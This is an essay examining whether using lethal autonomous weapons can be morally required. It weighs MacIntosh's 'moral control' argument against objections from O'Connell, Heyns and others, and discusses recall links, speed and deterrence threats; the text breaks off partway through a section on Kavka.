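# Can using a lethal autonomous weapon be morally required? The case for and against delegating killing to machines

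## What autonomous weapons are and what the dispute is about

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Navies have had simple ones since about 1980, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles. For more than a decade, lawyers, philosophers and governments have argued over whether anyone may build such weapons or use them to kill people. A few writers go further and ask whether anyone could ever have a duty to use one.

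Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, thinks using a lethal autonomous weapon can be morally required. In *Fire and Forget* (2021), he describes about a dozen situations in which it would be right to activate a weapon and leave it to finish on its own. He argues for a standard of "moral control", which requires that the right thing happens, regardless of who or what decides it.

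Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer, argued in a 2014 book chapter that law and ethics require a human to make the decision to kill close to the time of the killing. As MacIntosh summarizes her reasoning, that moment is the last chance to reconsider, and anyone who leaves the decision to a machine abdicates responsibility for the death.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, studied these weapons as the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) urged states to suspend certain work on the weapons and argued that machines, however well they perform, should not have the power of life and death over people.

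According to Heyns, the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war implicitly require that a human make any decision to use lethal force, so any killing decided on by an automated process is arbitrary. Asaro also appeals to the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people through custom, principles of humanity and the public conscience when no specific rule applies.

### Selecting and attacking

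The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, both define autonomous weapons by two functions, selecting and attacking targets. The international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that there is no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. The usual working assumption is that an operator gives the machine a zone to search and a target profile, such as armoured vehicles of a certain shape, and the machine attacks whatever its sensors match to that profile. Because the operator chooses only the category and the machine chooses the individual target, the operator may not know which vehicle the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

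In September 2026 states meeting in Geneva adopted a non-binding description along the same lines: a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari thinks the wording leaves a good deal open, because it depends on what a system is capable of, and many parts of a large network of sensors and launchers can contribute to an attack. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks clarified for the record that a weapon that finds its own targets within a category counts as autonomous. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have picked out themselves.

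Heyns warned that autonomy in weapons has nothing to do with free will or moral agency. An autonomous weapon does not even have to contain artificial intelligence, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in explaining the talks.

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, because a person watches through its camera, picks the target and fires. This is true even if the pilot is on another continent, because autonomy depends on who decides to kill.

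A guided missile comes closer to being autonomous. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch it, usually from long-range radar data and without seeing the target, and the missile then uses its own navigation and radar to find and destroy the aircraft. It is a fire-and-forget weapon, meaning that it needs no guidance or approval after launch. Most people still do not call it autonomous, because the pilot chose the target. Many Ukrainian drones now work similarly. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* describes how the operator marks a target for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the drone keeps homing in on it if jamming cuts the link. Horowitz admits that the line is blurred. If homing in on something counts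 as selecting it, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War. MacIntosh needs a sharp line less, because he treats autonomous weapons as one kind of fire-and-forget weapon, and some of his arguments apply equally to a bullet.

A landmine also kills without anyone's approval, and nobody knows in advance whom it will kill. But it does not search for targets, and it explodes under whatever presses on it, whether a soldier or a child. Heyns distinguishes automatic machines, such as household appliances, which work in structured and predictable settings, from autonomous ones, which can function in open and changing surroundings. By that distinction, a mine is an automatic device that armies leave in an open setting, and that is much of what is wrong with it.

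### Weapons already in service

The best-known example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and that more than twenty other states have since adopted. Sari writes that it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at threats, then check whether it has hit them, without operator input during the engagement. Horowitz explains that with guns of this type, a person normally identifies the incoming missiles or planes and fires at them. When there are too many to handle, the operator switches on an automatic mode, and can stop the gun with an override switch.

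Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area until it detects a target. It looks for a certain type of radar and destroys it. Horowitz thinks the Harpy is arguably already a fully autonomous weapon, and a fairly predictable one, though it will strike a radar whether it is on a military base or on top of a school.

Samsung Techwin built guard robots for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea that detect targets with infrared sensors. Humans operated them when Heyns wrote in 2013, but they also had an automatic mode. Of these three systems, only the guard robots are meant to target people. A Phalanx can bring down a crewed aircraft and a Harpy can kill a radar's crew, but most of the moral argument is about machines that aim at human beings, because the objection that a target has a right to a human decision applies only to people.

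It is uncertain how far such targeting has spread by 2026. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets entirely on its own. Campaigners, however, cite growing reports of autonomous weapons already in combat, as in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Outsiders often cannot check, because public information does not always show how involved a human was in a given attack.

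### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons describe the human role in terms of a loop that runs from sensing through deciding to acting. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. Taranis, a British prototype combat drone, could search for and locate enemies by itself but needed authority from mission command to engage them. A human is on the loop if the weapon will attack unless that person vetoes it, as when a Phalanx runs in automatic mode with an operator at the override switch. Humans are out of the loop if nobody has any part after activation. Even then, Heyns observed, people remain in a "wider loop", since they program the weapon's goals and decide whether to switch it on and, if necessary, off.

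Heyns doubted that giving a human supervisor a veto is a sensible compromise between having a person approve every shot and having a person approve none. Robots often make decisions in nanoseconds. A person needs about a quarter of a second, or 250 million nanoseconds, to react to a flash of light, and longer to judge what it is. The supervisor may also have no practical access to the information on which the machine acted, and so no grounds for overruling it. In such conditions, Heyns considered the human to be out of the loop in fact, and the weapon to be autonomous.

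This problem is most serious in a single fast engagement. An override can still stop a gun from firing at the next target, and a munition that circles for an hour before it strikes may leave plenty of time to intervene. Engineers could also slow the machine down until a human can follow it, but speed was often the reason for having it, which is why MacIntosh rejects a human on the loop in such cases. Many opponents of autonomous weapons instead ask for "meaningful human control". They want a person to have enough understanding of an attack, and enough power over it, to be its real author, but they disagree about what counts as enough.

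### The rules on killing in war and in peacetime

Several later arguments depend on whether a machine could follow the rules that bind soldiers and police. Strictly speaking, the machine itself has no duties. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems, government experts at the UN provisionally accepted that the laws of war place obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The legal question is whether the people who send the weapon can meet their own obligations when they use it.

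Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objects but never civilians. MacIntosh's version, that attackers should target combatants before civilians, is weaker than the law. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in a guerrilla war an observer can often tell who is taking part only by interpreting people's behavior. Military necessity limits violence to what serves an important military objective.

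Proportionality requires a commander, before attacking a lawful target, to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage, and not to attack if the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for weighing the two, so lawyers ask what a reasonable military commander would have judged in good faith. The answer changes with the course of the war, since a bridge that matters little one day may decide a battle a few days later.

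Those who plan an attack must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A person who picks the target can check it before launch, but if the machine will pick it, there is no particular target to check yet. Sari argues that the duty attaches to the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can discharge it in full at activation, whereas the ICRC, on Sari's reading, expects the operator to have done so before launch. Proportionality raises the same timing problem, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm from striking a target that nobody has identified. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates what can go wrong between launch and strike with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while, then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes.

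Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are no longer lawful targets. Commanders also may not order that there be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. Heyns thought that robots would have difficulty detecting whether someone was wounded or surrendering. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking these rules.

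Outside war, human rights law governs lethal force and is much stricter than the law of war. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy combatant without first attempting an arrest. A police officer may use force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion, so the danger a person poses at that moment matters much more than the side they are on. MacIntosh offers his defence for "War and Peace" but spells out only the wartime principles. For the rest he relies on the moral idea that a person can be liable to be killed, meaning that their own conduct or role has removed their moral protection against being killed. Someone, such as a reluctant conscript, can be a lawful target without being liable in this sense.

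### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about autonomous weapons often slide between these claims:

- Developing them is permissible.
- Using them is sometimes permissible.
- Using one is sometimes a duty.
- A human must always make the final decision to kill.

If using an autonomous weapon is a duty, it is also permissible, but it can be permissible without being a duty. A commander might be free to send either an autonomous weapon or a crewed one. MacIntosh often writes of uses that are "appropriate" or "legitimate", and at other times of what one should do. He gets from permission to duty by assuming that the person deciding seeks to maximize expected moral utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's moral value multiplied by its probability. If morality demands the act with the highest expected moral utility, and that act is activating the weapon, then activating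 it is a duty. A reader who thinks morality leaves people some choice among acceptable acts can agree that using the weapon is permissible in all of his examples without agreeing that it is a duty in any of them.

Developing an autonomous weapon is also different from using one. A state could build one only to threaten with it, or to practise defending against it. The experts' 2025 draft would have let states keep even weapons that nobody could lawfully use, but only as many as they needed for training and developing countermeasures.

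The demand that a human always make the final decision contradicts both claims about use if "final decision" means approving the particular target, because an autonomous weapon by definition attacks without that approval. The demand does not rule out development, since a state could build the machine and never switch on its automatic mode. But people also use "final decision" more loosely, to mean the decision to activate the weapon. A human makes that decision in the wider loop, so a Harpy meets the demand and the contradiction disappears. Heyns's statement that a human being "somewhere" must take the decision to initiate lethal force could, on its own, have either meaning. O'Connell insists on a decision near the time of the killing, which fits only the first meaning.

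MacIntosh needs only one sound example to refute the claim that using autonomous weapons is always wrong. But it could still be wrong to use any autonomous weapon that anyone is able to build, for example because it mistakes civilians for soldiers or because nobody would answer for its errors. The example also wouldn't settle whether governments should ban the weapons, since a law can reasonably forbid something that is right on rare occasions.

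His opponents could change their demand from "a human must always decide" to "a human must decide unless the stakes are high enough". The demand would then not apply in a high-stakes emergency, so it would no longer conflict with a duty to use the weapon. Heyns does not make this exception. He holds that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no other consideration can justify using them, however technically competent they are.

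## MacIntosh's argument that a human need not make the final decision

MacIntosh asks us to choose between a morally bad human who would kill someone who does not deserve to die and a morally good robot that would kill only someone who does. He thinks we would pick the robot, and concludes that a human need not always have meaningful control over a killing. He cares about moral control, meaning that morality governs what happens and the right thing results.

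The example refutes the view that human control outweighs everything else. But it can't show that human control is worth nothing, because the robot in it also produces the better result. A clearer test would compare a good robot with a good human who would kill the same person. If only the result matters, it should make no difference which of them does it. Someone who still prefers the human thinks human control has some value of its own, and can consistently choose the robot when the only alternative is a murderer.

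It is also unclear how much moral control requires. If a stray shell happens to kill only a murderer, the outcome may be right, but morality did not control it. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) set a high standard, arguing that people should let a machine choose its own behaviour only when it can "do the right things for the right reasons", at least in the settings where they expect it to operate. Such a machine would have to be able to justify its choices when challenged and learn from its moral mistakes. The standard in *Fire and Forget* is much lower. Some of the machines in its examples, such as a gun that shoots at whatever appears on radar, have no grasp of reasons, so the person who switches them on has to supply the reasons. Moral control over a simple weapon therefore depends on how well that person judged the situation in advance.

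In the 2016 article, MacIntosh also argues for automation more broadly. Much of law and morality consists of rules, and a machine can follow rules without fatigue, bias or fear. Programmers can take their time writing the rules, while colleagues, judges and interest groups check the work for bias. He concludes that anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to administer and enforce as much of the law as possible. He imagines a country that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that this side would use the weapons for revenge. If the country instead sent autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself, it might spare more lives and bring about a more lasting peace.

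MacIntosh concedes that this may rest on a false picture of law. Some people see law as a continuing argument over ambiguous rules, and proportionality fits that description well. He also thinks a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier, because recognizing objects is harder to automate than weighing risks against objectives. That is awkward for a defender of autonomous weapons, since telling a soldier from a farmer partly depends on recognition.

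### Three questions about looking again

MacIntosh compares O'Connell's last chance to reconsider with the final phone call to a governor who can still stay an execution. He then divides the issue into three questions. When an autonomous weapon is about to kill, should anyone reconsider the decision? Should they reverse it? And should a human or the weapon be the one to reconsider it?

The first two questions are distinct because a person can reconsider the original decision and then confirm it. A rule requiring a human to reconsider therefore seems to have almost no downside. It might prevent a terrible mistake, and MacIntosh imagines an opponent asking what harm it could do.

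MacIntosh's answer assumes that the person activating the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable goals, and chooses whatever act has the highest expected moral utility. Before activating it, she considers its design, where it will operate, whether it is likely to comply with the laws of war, and whether it can distinguish people who are liable to be killed from people who are not.

Someone like this cannot expect to do worse by looking again if looking has no drawbacks and she will respond sensibly to what she sees. So in each of MacIntosh's cases, either the second look must have a drawback, such as taking time or needing a radio link that an enemy could break into, or she must judge worse than she did before. MacIntosh does not try to show how often this happens. He describes situations in which reconsidering has lower expected moral utility "by hypothesis", and concludes that in those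 situations one should deliberate for as long as the time pressure allows and then activate the weapon.

### Plans made with a clear head

In the first kind of situation, a commander expects to think more clearly when she activates the weapon than later, when she will face the confusion of battle or temptations she now judges she ought to resist. So she makes a plan, activates the weapon, and does not call it back when the temptation comes, reminding herself that she was better placed to decide earlier. MacIntosh takes this reasoning from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained in *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason* (1987) why it is rational to make plans and keep to them. People have limited time and attention, and a plan they keep reconsidering is of little use.

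This is good advice for someone who launches calmly and will panic later, but bad advice for someone who launches in anger or under fire and would be calmer in an hour. MacIntosh's commander has close to ideal judgment when she activates the weapon and becomes fallible afterwards, but a real commander's judgment can just as easily be worse at activation than later.

The reasoning also suits a guided missile better than an autonomous weapon. A pilot who has picked out an aircraft may know as much about it at launch as at any later point. The operator of an autonomous weapon may have thought carefully about whether to attack armoured vehicles in a valley, but she can't have considered whether one particular vehicle is carrying wounded soldiers.

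The published abstract of MacIntosh's chapter does not address this difference. It compares an autonomous attack to justified rifle fire that a robotic carrier delivers on a commander's authority, "assuming a legitimate target". If the commander has already identified the target, the robot only delivers the fire, and most opponents of autonomous weapons would have little objection.

The commander in this case could recall the weapon but chooses not to, so the case doesn't require a weapon that nobody can recall either. She could keep the recall button and use it only if something happened that her plan had not allowed for.

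### Immediate horror and long-term benefit

A commander might also know that she will be horrified when the moment comes, but judge that the long-term good outweighs the horror. MacIntosh's example is the decision to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the hope that deterrence would save more lives than the bombs took. If that was the expectation, he says, nobody should have radioed the planes to call off the mission. *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (MacIntosh 2014) uses the example without a caveat. By 2021 he had added a note that he takes no stand on the real reason for the bombing, since many now argue that it was meant to intimidate the Soviet Union.

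A bigger problem than the example's history is that MacIntosh assumes his commander seeks to respect the rule of distinction, but the bombs destroyed two cities full of civilians. If the plan was to shock Japan into surrendering, their deaths were not a side effect of an attack on something else. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, describes a man who bombs civilians to scare the enemy into surrender, and explains that a Kantian would condemn him for using innocent people's deaths merely as a means to his goal.

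If distinction is a rule the commander may never break, she could not have ordered the bombing, and if somebody else had ordered it, she should have radioed the planes. If distinction is only one of the things she weighs, saving enough lives can outweigh it, so her respect for the laws of war protects civilians much less than it first appears to.

MacIntosh could make the same argument without the example of Hiroshima. An attack on an army barracks might kill hundreds of young conscripts and end a siege that is starving a city. If the commander foresaw the horror of the attack and took it into account when she decided, feeling it later gives her no new reason to stop. She should be less confident that the attack will end the siege than that it will kill the conscripts, though, because the deaths are nearly certain and ending the siege depends on how the enemy reacts. MacIntosh's cases about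 threats rely on a different reason for sticking to the decision, which is that the enemy has to believe that nobody will reconsider it.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

MacIntosh argues that if using a weapon were permissible only when someone could reconsider at the point of lethality, it would never be permissible to fire a gun, because nobody can stop a bullet once it reaches the skin. He concludes that a weapon that hits seconds after the decision differs only in degree from one that hits hours, days or even years later.

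This works against a demand for reconsideration at the very last instant, but a more reasonable demand is that a person decide as late as is practical, while looking at the target. Unlike the rifleman, the operator of an autonomous weapon does not meet that demand. And although elapsed time is a matter of degree, a lot can change during it. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends the use of weapons that nobody supervises after launch, accepts that precautions will probably have to be more extensive the further apart release and impact are in space and time.

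MacIntosh's other version of the case is more useful because it describes a real design choice. Engineers could make a weapon recallable, but it would then need a radio or similar link, which an enemy could use to take it over. If the mission is worth carrying out with an unrecallable weapon, MacIntosh sees no reason to add a link that hackers could exploit.

How much worse depends on what the channel can do. If it accepts only an instruction to abort, an enemy who breaks in can save the target but can't turn the weapon on anyone else. Operators can also limit a weapon without any radio link. Wood's examples are a weapon with a five-mile range, which will not attack a city fifty miles away, and one programmed to deactivate an hour after launch. Neither limit helps if a school bus arrives after ten minutes, but both reduce what can go wrong.

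### What the power to recall is worth

MacIntosh gives no numbers, but his reasoning implies a test. The power to recall a weapon is worth having only if:

chance of rightly aborting × harm avoided > chance of wrongly aborting × harm that follows + cost of delay

In a hypothetical case, a commander is about to send an autonomous weapon against a rocket launcher and can fit the weapon with a recall link. There is a 2% chance that the operator will rightly call off the strike, for example because a bus has stopped next to the launcher, and save ten lives. There is a 10% chance that the operator will call it off by mistake, perhaps because the picture is blurred, and that the launcher will then kill five people.

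On average the link saves 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 lives and loses 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, so it does more harm than good even if it causes no delay. Suppose instead that the launcher is beside a busy road, so the chance of rightly aborting is 10%. The link then saves 0.10 × 10 = 1 life on average, and does more good than harm as long as the delay leads to fewer than 0.5 deaths on average. With no delay, the link saves as many lives as it loses when the chance of rightly aborting is 5%.

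The chance of rightly aborting is how often the strike turns out to be wrong multiplied by how often the operator notices in time when it does. A figure of 2% could mean that strikes almost never go wrong, or that one in five goes wrong and the operator catches only a tenth of those. The recall link fails the test in both cases, but in the second the commander should get the operator a better camera or reconsider sending the weapon. She can't use the test to decide whether to send it, because the test only compares launching with the link and launching without it.

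The weapon could also abort the attack itself. When reconsideration is appropriate, MacIntosh thinks it "matters less what makes the call" than that the call is right, and a machine that can detect a change in the moral situation may be faster than a human and will not get tired. The same test applies, using the machine's chances of being right and wrong instead of the operator's, so a machine that reliably recognizes a bus could pass even if a tired human would not.

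### Precision and speed

MacIntosh, citing the roboticist Ronald Arkin, argues that human intervention can make an attack less accurate. This can happen when the surroundings make the machine's job easy or when the machine has better senses than a person.

MacIntosh's example of easy surroundings is a weapon that defends an aircraft carrier. It shoots down whatever appears on radar, giving priority to large, fast, close objects that do not identify themselves as civilian when the ship queries them. He says nothing needs to be over a carrier, so anything there is an enemy. This is not literally true, because a carrier's own aircraft constantly fly over it, but the crew could add a signal that identifies friendly planes. An airliner with a broken transponder is a harder problem. The example is still one of his most persuasive, because there are few civilians on the open sea and the targets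 are mostly missiles and aircraft.

He also imagines a region that contains only enemies, none of whom deserves to survive, where a machine might be more thorough than a human. Thoroughness is a dubious advantage here, because enemy soldiers can surrender or fall wounded, and the region would then contain people who are not legitimate targets, even if no one had entered or left. A weapon that missed this change would shoot them, however precise its aim.

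MacIntosh's example of better senses is a metal detector that can identify who is carrying a weapon and is "therefore a genuine threat". But police officers and, in many places, farmers carry guns, and a soldier who is surrendering may still have a rifle on his back. Even if the detector is accurate, carrying a weapon is not what makes a person liable to be killed. Leveringhaus finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge whether an individual is a combatant, and expects armies to prefer targets that machines can identify more easily, such as tanks, missiles and submarines.

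Even those need care. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car by radar, sound and vibration but can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its operators could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers aren't working but enemy tanks are still out. Borrowing a distinction from Sean Welsh, Wood says these operators are in the "policy loop", where people set the weapon's rules, but not in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. He considers this a form of meaningful human control, so he accepts many of the same weapons as MacIntosh while still requiring that a human control them.

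Speed is a separate advantage. MacIntosh writes that a weapon that has to wait for an operator to approve each target will kill fewer of the people it should kill and spare fewer of those it should spare. The ship-defence guns that Horowitz describes have an automatic mode, which shows that this delay can be a real problem.

Fast action is valuable only when waiting is dangerous. An incoming missile will hit a ship in seconds, but an enemy depot will usually still be there after someone has checked it. Speed also lets a weapon do more good or more harm before anyone can interfere, depending on whether it has picked the right targets or confused refugees with soldiers. The argument from speed therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the weapon is accurate.

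### Training a robot in battle

In one of MacIntosh's cases, events have forced a robot's makers to test it in live combat while it is still learning to make moral decisions. MacIntosh suggests that the expected moral utility of letting it learn may be greater than that of giving a human the chance "to acquire or express a scruple". The 2021 version adds a reason missing from the 2014 version: once one robot has learned to decide well, its makers can copy what it has learned into many others, which spreads the benefits to future battles.

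The people the robot wrongly kills while it learns get none of those benefits. A commander who adds up expected moral utility can weigh their deaths against the lives that later robots save. But anyone who thinks it wrong to use people merely as means will see this as an experiment on people who never agreed to take part.

The case also gives no reason why the human has to leave. An operator who overrules the robot shows it where it went wrong, which is useful if the aim is to teach it. MacIntosh suggested in 2016 that a robot might acquire morality by copying people's unsystematic moral reflexes, which would be hard if nobody were there to display them. For his argument to work, he would need a situation in which the robot learns better from its own uncorrected mistakes or the battle moves too fast for correction.

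Defenders of autonomous weapons disagree about those that can learn in the field. Wood thinks armies should probably not deploy them, because his argument for human control assumes that people finalize the program before launch. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons does not necessarily rule out their acceptable use under some restricted conditions. At most, Miller's position helps MacIntosh show that some uses are permissible.

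### Guarding a remote installation

MacIntosh's final example is an army that is short of people and can protect a remote power installation only by using an autonomous weapon. He calls this a case of "justifiable landmines" because critics often cite landmines against his way of thinking.

MacIntosh thinks critics misunderstand what is wrong with mines. He argues that the mistake is laying them with no plan to deactivate them, even though the reasons for having them will predictably lapse when the fighting stops, if not before. In his view, mines would be acceptable if they decayed into something harmless, or if the army had arranged in advance to switch them off and collect them.

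That explains the case of the farmer who loses a leg ten years after a war, but a mine can also kill a farmer during the war. MacIntosh covers this by also requiring that the mines be well designed to harm only the enemy, or that the situation make it virtually certain that only the enemy could come across them, for instance because nobody else would approach without the disarming code. Few real minefields meet this condition, though the installation might if it is remote enough and fenced.

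His diagnosis also counts against some autonomous weapons. Leveringhaus wonders how, after a war, anyone would regain control of an autonomous submarine in an undisclosed part of the ocean, and notes that such weapons could remain far more combat-ready than old mines. A submarine that nobody can recall is safe from hackers, but if it also has no timer, its owners have made the same mistake as an army that lays permanent mines. So the advantage MacIntosh claims for unrecallable weapons needs a limit, like the one he accepts for mines.

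Using the autonomous weapon to guard the installation would be much harder to justify under the stricter rules of peacetime, when the person climbing the fence might be a thief or a protester. An alarm, a locked door or a remotely controlled camera would also provide much of the protection, and the example no longer supports the argument if there is another way to guard the installation.

### New facts and moral learning

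MacIntosh thinks people should still pay attention to what happens after launch. If a commander learns that many more people will die than she predicted, he says, she has a reason to reconsider and perhaps abort. If the weapon is slow but cannot be recalled, she may have a duty to warn the people it is heading for. But she may not treat compassion that she foresaw as a reason to reconsider. When she launched, she had already taken into account that she would be tempted to call the weapon off, so she learns nothing new when she feels that temptation.

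MacIntosh gives more attention to an objection drawn from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's essay *Equity and Mercy* (1993). A person may plan a killing because she thinks justice requires it, find that she cannot face doing it, and conclude that justice requires mercy instead. She has come to see that any death is worse than she thought, even though the number of deaths has not changed. If a machine had done the killing, she might never have learned this.

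MacIntosh accepts that some killings are like this. For those, he says, people should either keep the ability to recall the weapon or build a machine that can learn in the same way and abort by itself. But he thinks that in many cases nobody will learn anything. A person may already know how horrible it is to kill, and the mere possibility of a surprise is not a reason to wait. If it were, nobody could ever act, since any decision might bring a surprise. People can also learn afterwards by studying film of the attack, visiting the scene, or talking to witnesses and the relatives of the dead.

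What someone learns after killing can save later victims, but not the person she has killed. When she feels compassion, it is also hard to tell whether it is the predicted weakness or the insight Nussbaum describes, because the two may feel the same. MacIntosh's rule is clearest for someone who has killed before in similar circumstances. Someone who hasn't can predict that she will feel compassion, but would find it hard to predict what she will learn from it.

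Leveringhaus thinks something is lost even if nobody learns anything. Soldiers have often declined to fire at enemies they had orders to kill. The enemy had no right to be spared, but sparing him out of pity or mercy can still be better, and an autonomous weapon removes that chance. By Leveringhaus's own account, this makes the weapons harder to justify but does not rule them out, since saving enough lives could outweigh the lost opportunities for mercy.

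MacIntosh could include this in his calculation, but it would change the numbers. If an operator calls off a strike out of pity for a sleeping conscript, and nobody dies as a result, the abort should count as correct. MacIntosh tends to describe such feelings as temptation or squeamishness, which treats the aborts they cause as mistakes before anyone has examined the case.

### From "legitimate" to "required"

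MacIntosh needs two premises to show that the uses he calls legitimate are also duties. The first is that activating the weapon and then leaving it alone has higher expected moral utility than anything else the person could do. The second is that people are always morally required to do whatever has the highest expected moral utility.

The first premise is more demanding than it looks, because "anything else" includes sending soldiers, waiting, negotiating and not attacking. MacIntosh's reasons mostly concern whether to reconsider after launch. He assumes in his examples that launching was the best choice in the first place. This is fair, since he wants to show what would follow in such a situation, but a real commander would have to establish it.

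Many moral philosophers reject the second premise because they think people often have several permissible options. Suppose volunteers offer to guard the power installation, although an autonomous weapon could do it with slightly less total risk. If one must always do what is best, the volunteers act wrongly by standing guard. Most people would say they are free to take the risk. MacIntosh seems to allow some such freedom in a 2016 footnote. Following Susan Wolf's essay *Moral Saints* (1982), he says it is sometimes permissible to violate moral obligations, because people must be able to live their own lives. But Wolf's examples involve humour, art and personal projects. They give little reason to excuse a commander who could protect a village and prefers not to, since the villagers would suffer for that choice.

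Other philosophers reject the premise because they think some acts are wrong whatever their results. How much this weakens MacIntosh's argument depends on which acts they mean. A rule against deliberately killing civilians rules out the bombing of Hiroshima but not the defence of the carrier. Heyns's principle that machines must not decide whom to kill rules out every case in which the weapon selects people as targets.

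Other defenders of these weapons claim less than MacIntosh needs. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, concludes that there would be "strong moral reasons" to use autonomous weapons if they could reliably follow the laws of war. Stronger reasons against using them could still outweigh these. Wood says his defence of human control before launch is not necessarily an argument for using such weapons at all.

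MacIntosh could establish a duty in some of his cases without assuming that people must always do what is best. A ship's captain has a duty to protect the crew. If missiles are arriving faster than anyone can approve shots, and only a gun in automatic mode can stop them, then the captain must switch it on, provided that using it is permissible. This argument assumes only that someone with a duty must use the only permissible means of fulfilling it. It covers the captain and perhaps the power installation, if people's lives depend on the electricity, but not the commander who merely expects to think less clearly later, since she usually has other permissible ways to carry out her duty. And when the machine would be choosing human targets, O'Connell, Asaro and Heyns deny that using it is permissible.

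## Threats that work only if nobody can call them off

Unlike a ship's gun that shoots down a missile, the weapons in three of MacIntosh's cases do good through the threat to fire them, and if the threat works, nobody fires them. An enemy has less reason to give way if they suspect that the person making the threat will reconsider at the last moment, so the power to reconsider can do harm even if nobody uses it.

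MacIntosh calls the first a case of resolute choice. A commander warns an enemy that a weapon will strike unless the enemy meets a demand, and the warning works only if the enemy can predict that she will not reconsider. If the enemy refuses anyway, MacIntosh says the commander should activate the weapon and let it complete the strike.

The second case is a doomsday machine, which retaliates automatically and can't be recalled. O'Connell proposes making long-range missiles abortable, but an abort option would defeat the purpose of a doomsday machine, because its threat is believable only if nobody can stop it.

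In the third case, a weapon is so destructive and indiscriminate that nobody could use it without breaking the laws of war. MacIntosh thinks it could still be permissible to threaten to use it, provided that the threat is likely to do a great deal of good and makes it "fantastically unlikely" that anyone will have to carry it out. He adds that accidents, corruption and human error must all be extremely unlikely to set the weapon off. Because people might abuse such a weapon or react too slowly, he suggests that a very sophisticated artificial intelligence should perhaps control it.

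None of these cases requires a weapon that picks out its own targets. A doomsday machine could launch missiles at coordinates that somebody entered years earlier. But the machine, rather than a person, determines whether an attack has happened and therefore whether to strike.

### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Suppose a commander threatens to destroy an enemy garrison if the enemy shells a town, and the enemy shells it anyway. If destroying the garrison would stop further shelling, or make her next threat more credible, she has an ordinary reason to do it. The case is harder if the shelling is over, she will never need to threaten anyone again, and destroying the garrison would only kill more people. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* sets out the standard objection that such retaliation serves no useful purpose, because it comes only after deterrence has failed,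 and that no truly moral person who understood this could be ready to carry it out.

The resolute choice case draws on an argument the philosopher David Gauthier made in 1984. He argued that a rational person keeps a commitment if, when the time comes, she still thinks it was rational to make given what she knew then, even if it is a threat that has failed. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) explains the idea with two farmers who would both gain from helping each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had his neighbour's help he has no reason to return it. The neighbour foresees this and refuses, so both harvest alone. The first farmer would do better if he could bind himself to return the help.

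By 1994 Gauthier had noticed that the farmer who returns the help is still better off than if he had never promised it, while the commander who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it. He now thought that carrying out a failed threat was normally irrational, unless it belonged to a policy that was beneficial overall, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. No policy could make up for carrying out what he called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. He concluded that a rational person cannot knowingly and sincerely make such a threat. *Fire and Forget* cites only his earlier work on this point, although MacIntosh had discussed the change at length elsewhere. The change matters a great deal for doomsday machines because their threats are apocalyptic.

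### Right to threaten, wrong to carry out

The philosopher Gregory Kavka thought it could be right to form an intention to retaliate and still wrong to retaliate. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, which opens with an article from 1978, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to strike back, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of civilians, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that it should still form the intention, because doing so will very likely prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk of committing a terrible act. His conclusion contradicts a principle many moral philosophers have taken for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong.

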